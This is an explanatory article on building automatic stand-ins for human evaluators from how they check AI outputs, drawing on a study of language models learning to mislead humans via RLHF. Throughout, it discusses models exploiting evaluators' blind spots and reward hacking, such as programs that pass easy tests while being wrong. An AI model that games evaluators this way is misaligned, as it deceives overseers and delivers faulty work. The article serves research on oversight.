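# Building automatic stand-ins for human evaluators from the way they check AI outputs

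## What a stand-in for a human evaluator is

A stand-in for a human evaluator is an automatic procedure meant to give the same verdict on an AI system's output as a person would, even when the person would be wrong. Researchers use stand-ins when an experiment or a training run needs more human judgments than people can supply. Stand-ins are possible because people who judge AI outputs rarely check everything, and their shortcuts are often regular enough to write down.

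Suppose a computer science student has ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a language model is correct. The program should determine whether a cinema clerk can serve everyone in a queue, in order, and always give change. A ticket costs 25 roubles, each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The student enters a queue of 25, 25, 50, and the program prints "yes". The student then enters 25, 100, and it prints "no". Both answers are right, so the student approves the program. But the program gives change for a 100 only as three 25s, never as a 50 and a 25. Given 25, 25, 50, 100, it prints "no", although the clerk could serve all four people.

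The faulty program is invented, but the puzzle comes from a real study. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), college students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Running a couple of easy tests is a verification habit, a way evaluators regularly check outputs. Faults that show up only when a 50 has to be given as change are in a blind spot, a kind of error that the evaluators' habits regularly fail to catch.

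### Why training needs so many verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to raise a score derived from human judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a second neural network that takes a request and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software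 can check.

The third step needs verdicts faster than any team of people could give them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes about 40 contractors and some 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The reinforcement learning that followed ran for 256,000 episodes, each ending in an answer that needed a score, and no person scored any of them. At the student's pace of ten minutes a verdict, scoring them all would have taken one person about 43,000 hours, or more than twenty years of full-time work. Later runs are larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or 5.3 million outputs, which would take nearly 900,000 hours to score at the same pace. That run didn't need human verdicts because it used only mathematics, coding and logic problems, where a program can compare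 the answer with a known solution or run test cases.

Human feedback has been in short supply since the method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive". They instead fitted a reward function to a small sample of feedback, so that people judged less than 1% of what the game-playing and simulated-robot agents did. Their contractors compared video clips of one or two seconds and needed three to five seconds per comparison. Judging a program can take more than a hundred times as long.

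### Three scores for one output

Training guided by people's judgments involves three quantities, and Wen and colleagues give each a symbol. True correctness, R*, is whether the output is right by the best available standard. In their study, a program was correct if it passed all the tests for its problem (34 on average), and an answer to a question about a long text was correct if it matched the one that several readers had chosen without a time limit. The human verdict, R_human, is the judgment of an evaluator with ordinary limits on time and effort. The training reward, R_train, is the automatic score that the model learns to raise. Below, this is usually a stand-in's verdict.

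Suppose a stand-in runs the two easiest tests for the cinema puzzle and approves any program that passes both, much like the one Wen and colleagues built for programs. The faulty program has R* = 0, because a queue in the full suite exposes it, but the student and the stand-in both approve it, so R_human = 1 and R_train = 1. If a more suspicious student happens to try 25, 25, 50, 100, R_human drops to 0 while R_train stays at 1. If that queue is instead one of the stand-in's two tests, R_train is 0, but the first student still approves the program. A difference between R_train and R_human means that the stand-in has failed to copy the person, while one between R_human and R* means that the person has made a mistake. Whoever builds a stand-in tries to remove the first difference and leave the second as it is.

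The second gap can be wide. One evaluator in the study by Wen and colleagues wrote four tests for a program, saw it pass all four and said they were fully confident it was correct. The program, written by a model trained with RLHF, passed 26.8% of the full test suite.

R* is only a standard, and a test suite can miss faults too. Outside programming, the standard is often another set of judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the training score from a reference score, which requires three leading language models from different developers to agree on each criterion. The paper treats this panel as a stronger reference but explicitly not as ground truth, because the models agree with human graders in medicine and science only about as well as such graders agree with one another.

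The measure that matters most for oversight is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator or a stand-in approves. Suppose a student judges 100 programs, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right, and approves 18 of the wrong ones and 36 of the right ones. The false positive rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%. It differs from the overall error rate, which is 22 out of 100 because it also counts the four right programs the student rejected, and from the share of approved programs that are wrong, which is 18 out of 54, or a third. The students in Wen and colleagues' study had a similar false positive rate, approving 29.6% of the wrong programs from the base model, which is the model before it was trained on the reward.

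### When a human verdict can be wrong

This counting assumes that evaluators can be mistaken, but whether they can depends on what their verdicts are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who label outputs.

Human evaluators may act as an extension of the system's designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. A verdict is then wrong whenever the designers would have decided otherwise, and the designers are free to overrule it. Coyne reads InstructGPT this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

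Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a certain word offensive. In both cases the right answer does not depend on the annotator's own opinion, so the annotator can be wrong.

In the role of authority, annotators' decision settles a question because of who they are, typically a representative sample of the public. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a politically contested matter or decline to answer. The decision doesn't have to match an existing correct answer. Almost the only way annotators can go wrong is to give a verdict so unreasonable that it no longer addresses the question.

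Someone who checks a program is clearly giving evidence about a fact, so "false positive" and "blind spot" have a definite meaning there. Other tasks are harder to classify. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that its crowdworkers preferred longer answers. If their role was to give evidence about which answer was more accurate, that preference is a source of error, and a stand-in that shares it has copied a fault. If they had authority over how answers should read, their preference settles the question, and there is no R* separate from R_human. Labelling instructions often leave the role unclear. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose annotators were asked to check whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and had to guess whether to apply company policy, their own sense of these words or the community's. Coyne's remedy is to split the judgment into separate dimensions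 and decide the evaluator's role in each. Counting an evaluator's oversights also requires doing this first, because a summary can be both inaccurate and too long for someone's liking, and only the inaccuracy can be overlooked.

### How a stand-in differs from other automatic scores

Three other procedures also score outputs without a person present and are easy to mistake for a stand-in built from an evaluator's observed habits.

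A reward model is trained on labels that record which of two answers was preferred. In the usual version, the model assigns each answer a number r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is taken as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training adjusts the network's parameters so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. With enough choices from hurried students, such a model would learn their oversights along with everything else. But it needs a lot of choices, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. Nobody can tell from the model's parameters which habit it has learned, either. The labels can also come from a language model. The reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model, so any oversights it learned came from that model.

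A language model asked to judge quality needs no fitting and is cheap to use. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of generating and labelling a preference pair with openly available models at one to two cents. However, the model gives its own assessment, which can differ from a person's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human and language-model preferences between long answers with references and found substantially different patterns. In some cases the models responded to superficial features, such as the year of a cited work or the length of the answer, and they also differed from people in how they penalised inconsistent citations. A model can also disagree with people because its judgement is better. A strong current model would probably notice that the cinema program never hands out a 50 as change, and it would then disagree with the student because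 it was right. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) accordingly treats predicting human preferences and verifying correctness as separate tasks, even where the same language model does both. A language model asked only for a quality score is therefore not a stand-in, but it can become one if it is prompted to imitate a particular kind of evaluator and tested on whether it succeeds.

A full correctness check, such as running the whole test suite, is meant to estimate R* without modeling the human evaluator. It rejects the cinema program.

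Of the four stand-ins, only the one built from habits should approve the cinema program by design. Its builder watches evaluators at work in a pilot study, a small study run before the main one, and turns what they do into a rule. If the evaluators try two easy inputs, the stand-in does too. The rule needs far fewer observations than a reward model needs labels, and anyone can read it and see what it will miss. But it covers only the habits the builder noticed.

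### Where copied errors help, and where they do harm

The most immediate use of a stand-in is to take the place of a reward model when there are too few labels to train one. For reading questions, Wen and colleagues could train one reward model on 8,525 existing human evaluations and another on 38,716 recorded preferences. They found no dataset large enough to do the same for programs. Collecting 8,525 verdicts at ten minutes each would have taken about 1,400 hours, while their whole human study took 150 hours.

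Stand-ins also let researchers test an experiment cheaply before they pay people to take part. For this use, a stand-in should reproduce human errors, so that the test reveals the problems the real experiment would have. AlpacaFarm, a simulator by Dubois and colleagues, replaces crowdworkers with prompted language models at $6 per thousand judgments, about a fiftieth of the human price. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators roughly as often as another person did. Models trained on human judgments improved up to a point and then got worse. Models trained on that prompt's judgments appeared to keep improving for as long as training continued, so a team relying on it would have planned to train for far too long. The simulation reproduced the decline only after the researchers added random mistakes and disagreement between simulated annotators.

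In the same experiment, Dubois and colleagues found that more faithful simulators "train objectively worse models". People compared the resulting models' answers with those of a fixed reference model. The model trained on the error-prone simulation won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% it had started from, while the one trained on the consistent GPT-4 judge won 50%. This is one pair of training runs, and the simulation's errors were largely random. Random errors make the reward noisier, but a blind spot is worse because it is consistent, so a model can learn to exploit it during training.

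To study what happens when a model trains on the approval of people who check too little, researchers need a reward that contains those people's oversights. If the reward were a full test suite, they would have no oversight failures to observe. In a model meant for use, the same oversights do harm. A program that passes the two easy tests by a wrong method gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favor the correct one, and if the wrong method is easier to find, the model will tend towards it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while true correctness stays the same or falls. Developers already guard against it when they use learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

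When a model exploits a crude reward, people can usually see the damage. For example, Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that scored well on word overlap with reference texts but produced barely readable summaries. The damage is harder to see when a model exploits a stand-in that accurately copies human habits, because the model makes the kinds of errors that evaluators miss. Developers who spot-check its programs with two easy inputs will approve them too.

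## Observing how evaluators check outputs

A stand-in reproduces only the habits its builder has noticed, so the pilot study has to record what evaluators do before they reach a verdict. The study's conditions should let them behave as they would in the real evaluation.

### Matching the real evaluation

The safest pilot is a small version of the real evaluation, with the same people (or others from the same pool), interface, time limit, pay and kind of output. A difference in any of these can change how much people check. If the students in Wen and colleagues' study had worked from printouts, they would have had to trace the code by hand, and a stand-in based on them would run no tests.

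Pay also affects how much people check. The students earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one at 100% confidence, $4 or $2 at 75%, and $2 either way at 50%. A student who thinks a verdict has a 60% chance of being right would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming full confidence (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1). Further tests that raise the chance to 80% would add $1.60. Under a flat fee, those tests would earn the student nothing extra, so a pilot that paid a flat fee would probably record fewer tests. The scheme also distorts the confidence ratings, because claiming 100% pays best whenever a verdict is more likely right than wrong. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as probabilities.

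Evaluators also tend to check more strictly when more depends on the output. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) acknowledged that review tends to be stricter for code bound for production than for internal or experimental code. If the real evaluators know that a product depends on their verdicts, the pilot's participants should have the same reason to take care.

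It is less clear whether people check differently when they know that an AI system wrote the output. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. For AI-written requests, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. But *Plausible Is Not Enough*, their paper, also describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. A pilot should use the same labels as the real evaluation, but matching the difficulty of the outputs is probably more important.

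The builder also needs to know which outputs are correct. Otherwise the pilot will show which checks people run but not which errors they miss. Where a full test suite exists, the builder can sample outputs from the base model and run the suite on each. Planting errors by hand gives more control over the kinds of error, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The share of wrong outputs should also be realistic, since someone who has just seen nine correct programs may check the tenth less carefully.

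### Choosing a recording method

Five methods are in common use, and each misses something.

| Method | Cost | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tests run | Set up once, then almost free | Inputs, results, order and timing | Reading, mental checks, reasons for stopping |
| Mouse tracking | Cheap, and people can take part from home | Which text people uncover or scroll to, and for how long | Understanding; on an ordinary page, where people look in short texts |
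| Eye tracking | Equipment, calibration and usually a laboratory; webcams are cheaper but less precise | Where people look and for how long | Understanding and reasons |
| Thinking aloud | Hours of analysis for a few people | Reasons and some mental checks | Whatever people do without remarking on it |
| Questionnaire | Minutes per person | What people remember and choose to report | Forgotten, unnoticed or embarrassing habits |

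For programs, the test log is the natural starting point because it is exact and requires no extra work from the evaluator. It does not record faults that a student finds by reading the code, so a few participants should also think aloud.

Think-aloud studies can cover only a few people because the analysis is slow. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) collected 35 online videos, nearly 36 hours in all, of programmers building software by instructing a language model. Only six clearly met their criteria of uncut footage, a serious project and plenty of spoken commentary. One of these disappeared from its platform, and the remaining five lasted about eight and a half hours in total. The programmers evaluated code by scanning it rapidly, which a test log would not have captured, and by trying out the application. However, they were performing for an audience, and the selection left out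 anyone who worked in silence.

If evaluators work through a coding agent, their requests to it are another kind of log. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) includes instructions for extracting one to five observations per session about how a user checks the agent's work, such as whether they demand tests, inspect changes, or accept the result unverified. This makes long logs easy to process, but the conversation doesn't include checks that the user carries out elsewhere.

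### What annotators read and skip

When the output is text, evaluators check it mostly by reading, which an ordinary log doesn't capture. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded reading by tracking the mouse cursor. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each judged by three annotators. The page showed a prompt and two responses, all blurred, and annotators moved the cursor over the text to reveal it. Software logged how long the cursor stayed on each word, and the researchers ignored stays shorter than 160 milliseconds. They paid each of 300 crowdworkers $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or $900 for 3,000 judgments before any platform fees.

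In 54% of trials, annotators left a section of the page and came back to it. In 38.4% of cases they re-read the response they went on to choose, in 25.4% the rejected response, and in 26.1% the prompt. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, perhaps to confirm the decision.

Annotators paused on about 55% of the words in the responses. Some of the rest were words like "a" and "the", which readers take in without pausing. Annotators rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response and skipped more towards the end, especially in rejected responses. On average they skipped 21.7 words in a rejected response and 15.6 in a chosen one. (These counts must use a narrower definition than the coverage figure, since 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words.) de Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and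 stop reading it. Skipping the end of a chosen response matters more for a stand-in, because any error missed there is approved along with the response, whereas missing an error in a rejected response does no harm.

Agreement between annotators was low. Their choices matched 59% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.25. Annotators who agreed had covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues infer from this that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. The inference is weak because two people who both stop before an error in the last sentence can agree and both be wrong, and PreferRead has no independent record of which responses contained errors.

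Eye tracking gives a similar figure for coverage. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, had 24 people in a laboratory judge pairs of responses that averaged 58 words each. The participants' eyes never settled on 51% of the words. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected responses, which seems to contradict PreferRead, but several differences between the studies could explain this. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed the responses one after the other, so participants could not glance across and abandon the worse one. They also took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the source dataset, not from the participants' own choices. PreferRead is therefore the better guide to what evaluators skip before choosing between two responses shown side by side.

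The laboratory work took a lot of effort. The researchers had to calibrate the eye tracker for each person, correct for drift that assigned glances to the wrong line of text, and replace two of their 26 participants because of poor data.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track gaze outside the laboratory. Crowdworkers questioned language models about topics of their choice and rated the answers while their gaze and mouse movements were recorded on a page with no blurring. After removing 24 of 83 workers, mainly for poor tracking data or weak summaries of their conversations, the researchers had 1,336 tasks from 59 people. Mouse and gaze moved together on medium and long responses, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. An ordinary mouse log is therefore a reasonable record of reading only when people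 have to scroll.

People again paid most attention to the early part of a response, but exactly where they looked depended on the layout. In the right-hand response they focused on the opening words, and in the left-hand one on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. Individuals varied a lot. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read at all.

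### What programmers do and what they report

Surveys of programmers are larger than these reading studies, but they rely on memory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who write code. Each researcher described one recent task done with an AI tool and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The percentages below refer to the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify, and one account could mention several checks.

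| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual result | 16.2% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

About half the accounts mentioned only one kind of check. People's choice of check depended on the task. Of the 100 people who had made or changed a plot, 56 looked at the result, while 31 of the 88 who had been fixing an error reported only running the code. More experienced programmers did not report more kinds of check. A builder would therefore learn more by watching people do the relevant task than by selecting people for their years of experience.

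All of these figures are self-reported. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what respondents explicitly wrote, so someone who mentioned looking at a plot was not counted as having run the code, although they must have run it. Other respondents may have overstated how carefully they checked. A single recalled episode also hides how checking changes during a session. One respondent, for example, admitted reading less and relying more on running the code as the work dragged on. The accounts date from July and August 2025, when most respondents used chatbots rather than agents that run and test their own code. O'Brien and colleagues expect that future studies will need to observe scientists at work.

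Asking people how confident they are in their checking is no substitute for observing it. In the same survey, confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks people reported (0.05) but rose with their trust in the tool (a correlation of 0.33).

Eye tracking lets researchers directly compare what reviewers say they do with what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool and varied the labels between participants. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer, up to 60% longer in one complex passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between stops, which is shorter when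 people read line by line, did not change.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without being more thorough. Someone who counts extra time as thoroughness could reply that the participants' reports were accurate. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many each participant found, so the experiment can't settle which view is right. Even so, a builder who had only the interviews would not know whether "more thoroughly" meant more time, closer reading or both.

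People who check carefully in one part of a job don't necessarily do so in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved some kind of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. A pilot study that observed only code review would not show how the same people approve actions.

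Online questionnaires also need heavy screening. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including 251 from respondents who had finished implausibly fast. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models.

### Turning recordings into habits

Suppose the student judging the cinema program reads the code for two minutes, tries the two easy queues, gets the right answer each time, and approves the program with seven minutes left. The builder can note the number of checks (two tests), their kind (short queues whose answers are obvious), their order (reading first) and when the student stopped (after two passed tests, long before the time limit). Comparing many such records shows how much people differ.

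A failed test usually ends the session, so the average number of tests can understate how many an evaluator plans to run. For example, if evaluators always plan three tests but reject a program at the first failure, and each test has an even chance of exposing a wrong program, they run three tests on every correct program but an average of 1.75 on a wrong one (1 + 1/2 + 1/4). If 60% of the programs are wrong, the overall average is 2.25. A builder who rounds this down and has the stand-in run two tests gets one that approves a quarter of the wrong programs, while the evaluators approve an eighth. The log should include the reason for stopping (a failure, enough passes or running out of time), and the builder should count tests separately for sessions in which nothing failed.

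To record the kind of check, the builder needs categories that different people would apply in the same way. "I tested it" can mean running a program once or running a suite of automated tests. O'Brien and colleagues counted the phrase as running the code unless the respondent clearly described a suite. They drafted their categories from 106 accounts. All three researchers then classified 25 new accounts independently, discussed their disagreements, and did the same with another 25 before one of them classified the rest. Useful categories for test inputs include their length, whether they are boundary cases, and whether the evaluator knew the right answer beforehand.

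The order of checks matters because an early check can lead people to skip a later one. Someone who runs the program first and sees a plausible result may never read the code, and so miss a fault that running it didn't reveal but that they might have caught by reading first.

An average can also fail to match any evaluator. If half the evaluators run five tests and the other half only read the code, the mean is 2.5 tests, although no one runs two or three. The builder should look at each person's records before combining them. In PreferRead, few annotators re-read in all ten trials or in none, so their behavior varied from one item to the next as well as from person to person.

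### How many observations a pilot needs

The pilot behind the two-test stand-in for programs found an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. How precisely a pilot can estimate such an average depends on how much the counts vary. For independent observations with standard deviation s, the number needed for a 95% margin of error m is

n = (1.96 × s / m)²

If the standard deviation is 1.5 tests and the builder wants to know the average to within 0.3, n is (1.96 × 1.5 / 0.3)², or about 96.

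Observations are rarely independent, though, because a person who runs many tests on one program tends to run many on the next. If each person judges k programs and two counts from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the builder has to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten programs per person and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which raises the requirement to about 355 observations, or 36 people.

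Having each person judge more programs cannot make up for having too few people. A hundred observations from ten people carry only as much information as 27 independent ones, which gives a margin of about 0.57. Even with unlimited programs, ten people could not bring the margin below about 0.51. To reach 0.3 at this correlation, a pilot needs at least 29 people, however many programs each of them judges.

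The builder needs fewer observations if the people in the pilot are exactly those who will do the real evaluation. The results do not have to generalise to anyone else, so differences between people no longer count as sampling error. With a correlation of 0.3, these differences account for 30% of the variance. Removing them reduces the requirement to 70% of 96, or about 67 observations, which is seven programs for each of ten people.

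The average number of tests evaluators run is one of the easier things to estimate. Estimating a false positive rate of around 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 81 independent verdicts on wrong outputs (0.3 × 0.7 × (1.96 / 0.1)²), and verdicts on correct outputs don't help. Rare habits are even harder to measure. If nobody in 96 independent observations tries an empty input, evaluators might still do so about 3% of the time. A small pilot can therefore show what evaluators usually do, but it can't rule out rare habits.

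### When recording changes the habits

People who know that someone is studying their checking may check more than usual, and a stand-in that copies them will be too strict. The recording equipment can also affect their behavior. When de Langis and colleagues tested their blurred page, 20 of the 68 people who answered a follow-up survey mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window of text helped them focus, and seven complained that it slowed them down. Either effect could change how much people read. With a ten-minute limit on each program, slower reading would also leave less time for tests. The researchers acknowledge that their page is less natural than ordinary reading and say their findings should be interpreted within that setting.

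A study's instructions and setup can also shape behaviour. de Langis and colleagues told annotators to read both responses carefully, so annotators who are in a hurry in other settings may skip more. Chang and colleagues required at least 90 seconds of conversation on each topic, so their study can't show how soon people would otherwise have moved on. Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made them less careful, but the eye tracker below the screen may have made them more careful.

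Webcam recorders built into the code editor could let researchers observe evaluators in a more ordinary setting. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a recorder that logs which lines of code a developer views and for how long, without storing video. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues stress that it estimates which code a developer has seen, not whether the developer understood it. They have yet to test how accurately it identifies single lines during natural reading.

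A builder can measure these effects by randomly assigning some participants to the plain interface, which logs only tests, times and verdicts. If participants with eye or mouse tracking take nine minutes per program and the others take six, the reading data come from unusually slow sessions. The builder can compare approval rates and false positive rates in the same way. The plain log adds little distortion if the real evaluation will keep one too, because people then work under the same conditions in the study and the evaluation.

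Questions about strategy should wait until a participant has judged the last output. If participants are asked after the first program whether they tried a queue that needs a 50 as change, they will probably try one on the second program.

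## Turning observed habits into an automatic check

The programming reward in the study by Wen and colleagues is the main published example of a stand-in built from evaluators' habits. In their pilot study, evaluators often judged a program by writing simple tests for it, averaging 2.4 per program and avoiding complex inputs, such as large integers or strings. The researchers turned this habit into a rule that approves a program if it passes the two simplest tests for its problem and otherwise rejects it.

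The tests come from APPS, a benchmark of programming problems that each have a reference solution and a test suite, so nobody has to write new ones. Wen and colleagues treated a test as simpler if more of the base model's own programs passed it.

### Ranking the tests

The builder samples some programs for a problem from the base model, runs each on every test in the suite, and keeps the two tests that the most programs pass. During training, every new program for that problem runs on those two tests and earns a reward of 1 if it passes both and 0 otherwise.

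The table applies this to the cinema puzzle, with six invented programs and a suite of five queues. The right answer for each queue is in brackets.

| Program | A: 25, 25, 50 (yes) | B: 25, 100 (no) | C: 25, 25, 50, 100 (yes) | D: 25, 25, 50, 50, 100 (no) | E: queue C repeated 25,000 times (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct method, but slow | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
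| Gives change for a 100 only as three 25s | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Checks the total in the till, not the notes | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Turns away anyone with a 100 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Always prints "yes" | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| **Programs that pass** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **3** |

Queues A and B, the two that the hurried student tried, have the highest counts, so they become the stand-in's tests. The stand-in approves every program except the one that always prints "yes". Only the first program passes the whole suite, so the stand-in approves four of the five wrong programs, a false positive rate of 80%. One of the four uses a correct method that is too slow for a queue of 100,000 people, a flaw that short inputs can never expose. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) calls such programs "slow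 positives" when a weak suite marks them as correct.

This ranking doesn't require a person to look at the tests. But a test that is easy for a model may not be one a person would write. For example, five of the six programs would pass a test with a queue of 100,000 people who all hold a 25, as many as pass queue B, but no student would type it in.

The two easiest tests can also check the same thing. If the suite contained the queue 25, 25, all six programs would pass it, so it would replace B. The answer to both of the stand-in's tests would then be "yes", and the program that always prints "yes" would earn full reward. A student who had just seen two "yes" answers would probably try a queue that should produce a "no". A builder could avoid both problems by ranking only short inputs and requiring two tests with different answers, provided the pilot shows that evaluators choose their tests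 this way.

### What the rule keeps and what it drops

The rule roughly matches how many tests evaluators run and how easy those tests are. Its most important omission is probably reading. In the main study, students spent an average of 540 of the allowed 600 seconds on each base-model program. Typing in two or three short inputs takes perhaps a minute, so they must have spent most of the time reading the problem and the code or working out what the program should print.

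Wen and colleagues observed that students often began by looking for lines likely to fail in edge cases, such as code that looks up a position outside a list. One base-model program for the cinema puzzle checked the notes of the previous two people without making sure two people were ahead in the queue. Evaluators could easily tell from that line that the program was wrong. The stand-in doesn't read code, so it approves any such program that passes its two tests.

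A student also has to work out the right answer to a test before deciding whether the program has passed, and can get it wrong, whereas the stand-in takes the answer from the test suite.

The rule leaves out the students' uncertainty as well. They gave their confidence at one of five levels from 0% to 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Because the rule returns only 1 or 0, a program that left most students unsure can earn the same reward as one they all thought was obviously right. The rule also applies the same habits to every program, whereas the ten students who shared the work had different habits. Even so, its verdicts correlated with the students' almost as well as one student's did with another's.

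### Errors in one direction

The stand-in's two tests belong to the suite that defines correctness, so a correct program always passes both. The stand-in's only errors are therefore false positives, in which it accepts an incorrect program.

People make both kinds of error. The students misjudged 31.3% of base-model programs overall and approved 29.6% of the wrong ones. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review of the study's code published by ICLR Blogposts, measured the base model's accuracy at 35%. If x is the share of correct programs that the students rejected, then

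0.65 × 0.296 + 0.35 × x = 0.313

and x is about 0.34. This is only a rough estimate, partly because Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on a subset of the wrong programs, but it suggests that the students rejected about a third of the correct ones. Some of these rejections were really doubts, since a confidence of exactly 50% counted as a rejection. Others may have come from faulty tests. Before the main study, the researchers cut 20 recruits to 10, screening out people who cheated or were very careless, for instance by entering input in the wrong format and then declaring the program wrong.

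*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls an automatic checker "optimistic" if its scores are, on average, above the truth. The paper's audit, done before any training, includes selection error, which is the probability that the checker scores the worse of two outputs higher when their true quality differs, with a tie counting as half. In the cinema table, the stand-in's average score is 5/6 and the true average is 1/6, so the rule is very optimistic. Comparing the correct program with each of the five wrong ones produces four ties and one right choice, so the selection error is 40%. Guessing would give 50%. For any yes-or-no rule that never rejects a correct output, the selection error is half the false positive rate.

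The guarantee against rejecting correct programs depends on the suite's tests being correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran solutions listed as correct through the official tests for 122 problems from another benchmark, CodeContests, and for 35 of the problems, some of these solutions failed. In some cases, the problem allowed several right answers but the tests accepted only one. The two-test rule offers some protection against this, because a test that wrongly fails correct programs will tend to have a low pass count and is unlikely to rank among the easiest.

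A test suite can also miss errors. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. If so, a comparison that uses APPS as R* understates how many wrong programs the stand-in approves, and some of the students' rejections that it counts as false may have been correct.

### Missing details of the pilot

Wen and colleagues describe their pilot in two sentences. They don't report how many people took part, how many programs those people judged, where the programs came from or how much time they had. They give the average number of tests but not its spread, and they don't say how many verdicts depended on a test result and how many on reading. They also don't say how many base-model programs went into the ranking or how they broke ties, which are likely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 programs per problem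 for a similar purpose. With 16 programs, a test can have only 17 different pass counts, so a suite of 34 tests must contain ties.

Some of the missing details could change the rule. Wen and colleagues say that wrong programs from the base model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Suppose the pilot used similar programs, 65% of them wrong, and evaluators stopped at the first failure. In the extreme case where every wrong program failed its first test, an average of 2.4 tests would mean one test on each wrong program and five on each correct one (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.4). The evaluators would then be much stricter than a rule that runs two tests, because they would run five before approving a program.

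### A general recipe

To build a stand-in for another task, the builder should first choose to copy the habit that decides the most verdicts, which may not be the most common one. Suppose a pilot records 100 verdicts on programs. In every session the evaluator runs the example from the problem statement, but nearly all programs pass it, so this habit decides almost no verdicts. Twenty-five verdicts are rejections after a program fails one of the evaluator's own tests, 15 are rejections after reading the code, and 60 are approvals after every test has passed. A stand-in that only runs tests can reproduce at most about 85 verdicts, plus any of the other 15 where a test exposes the same fault. The builder can then decide whether a check for common edge-case errors is worth adding.

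The next step is to write the habit as a procedure that a computer can follow without judgment. For example, "run a few simple tests" is too vague and could become "run the two tests with the highest pass counts, choose at random between tied tests, and approve the program if it passes both within the time limit." The procedure also needs a rule for cases where an evaluator would be unsure.

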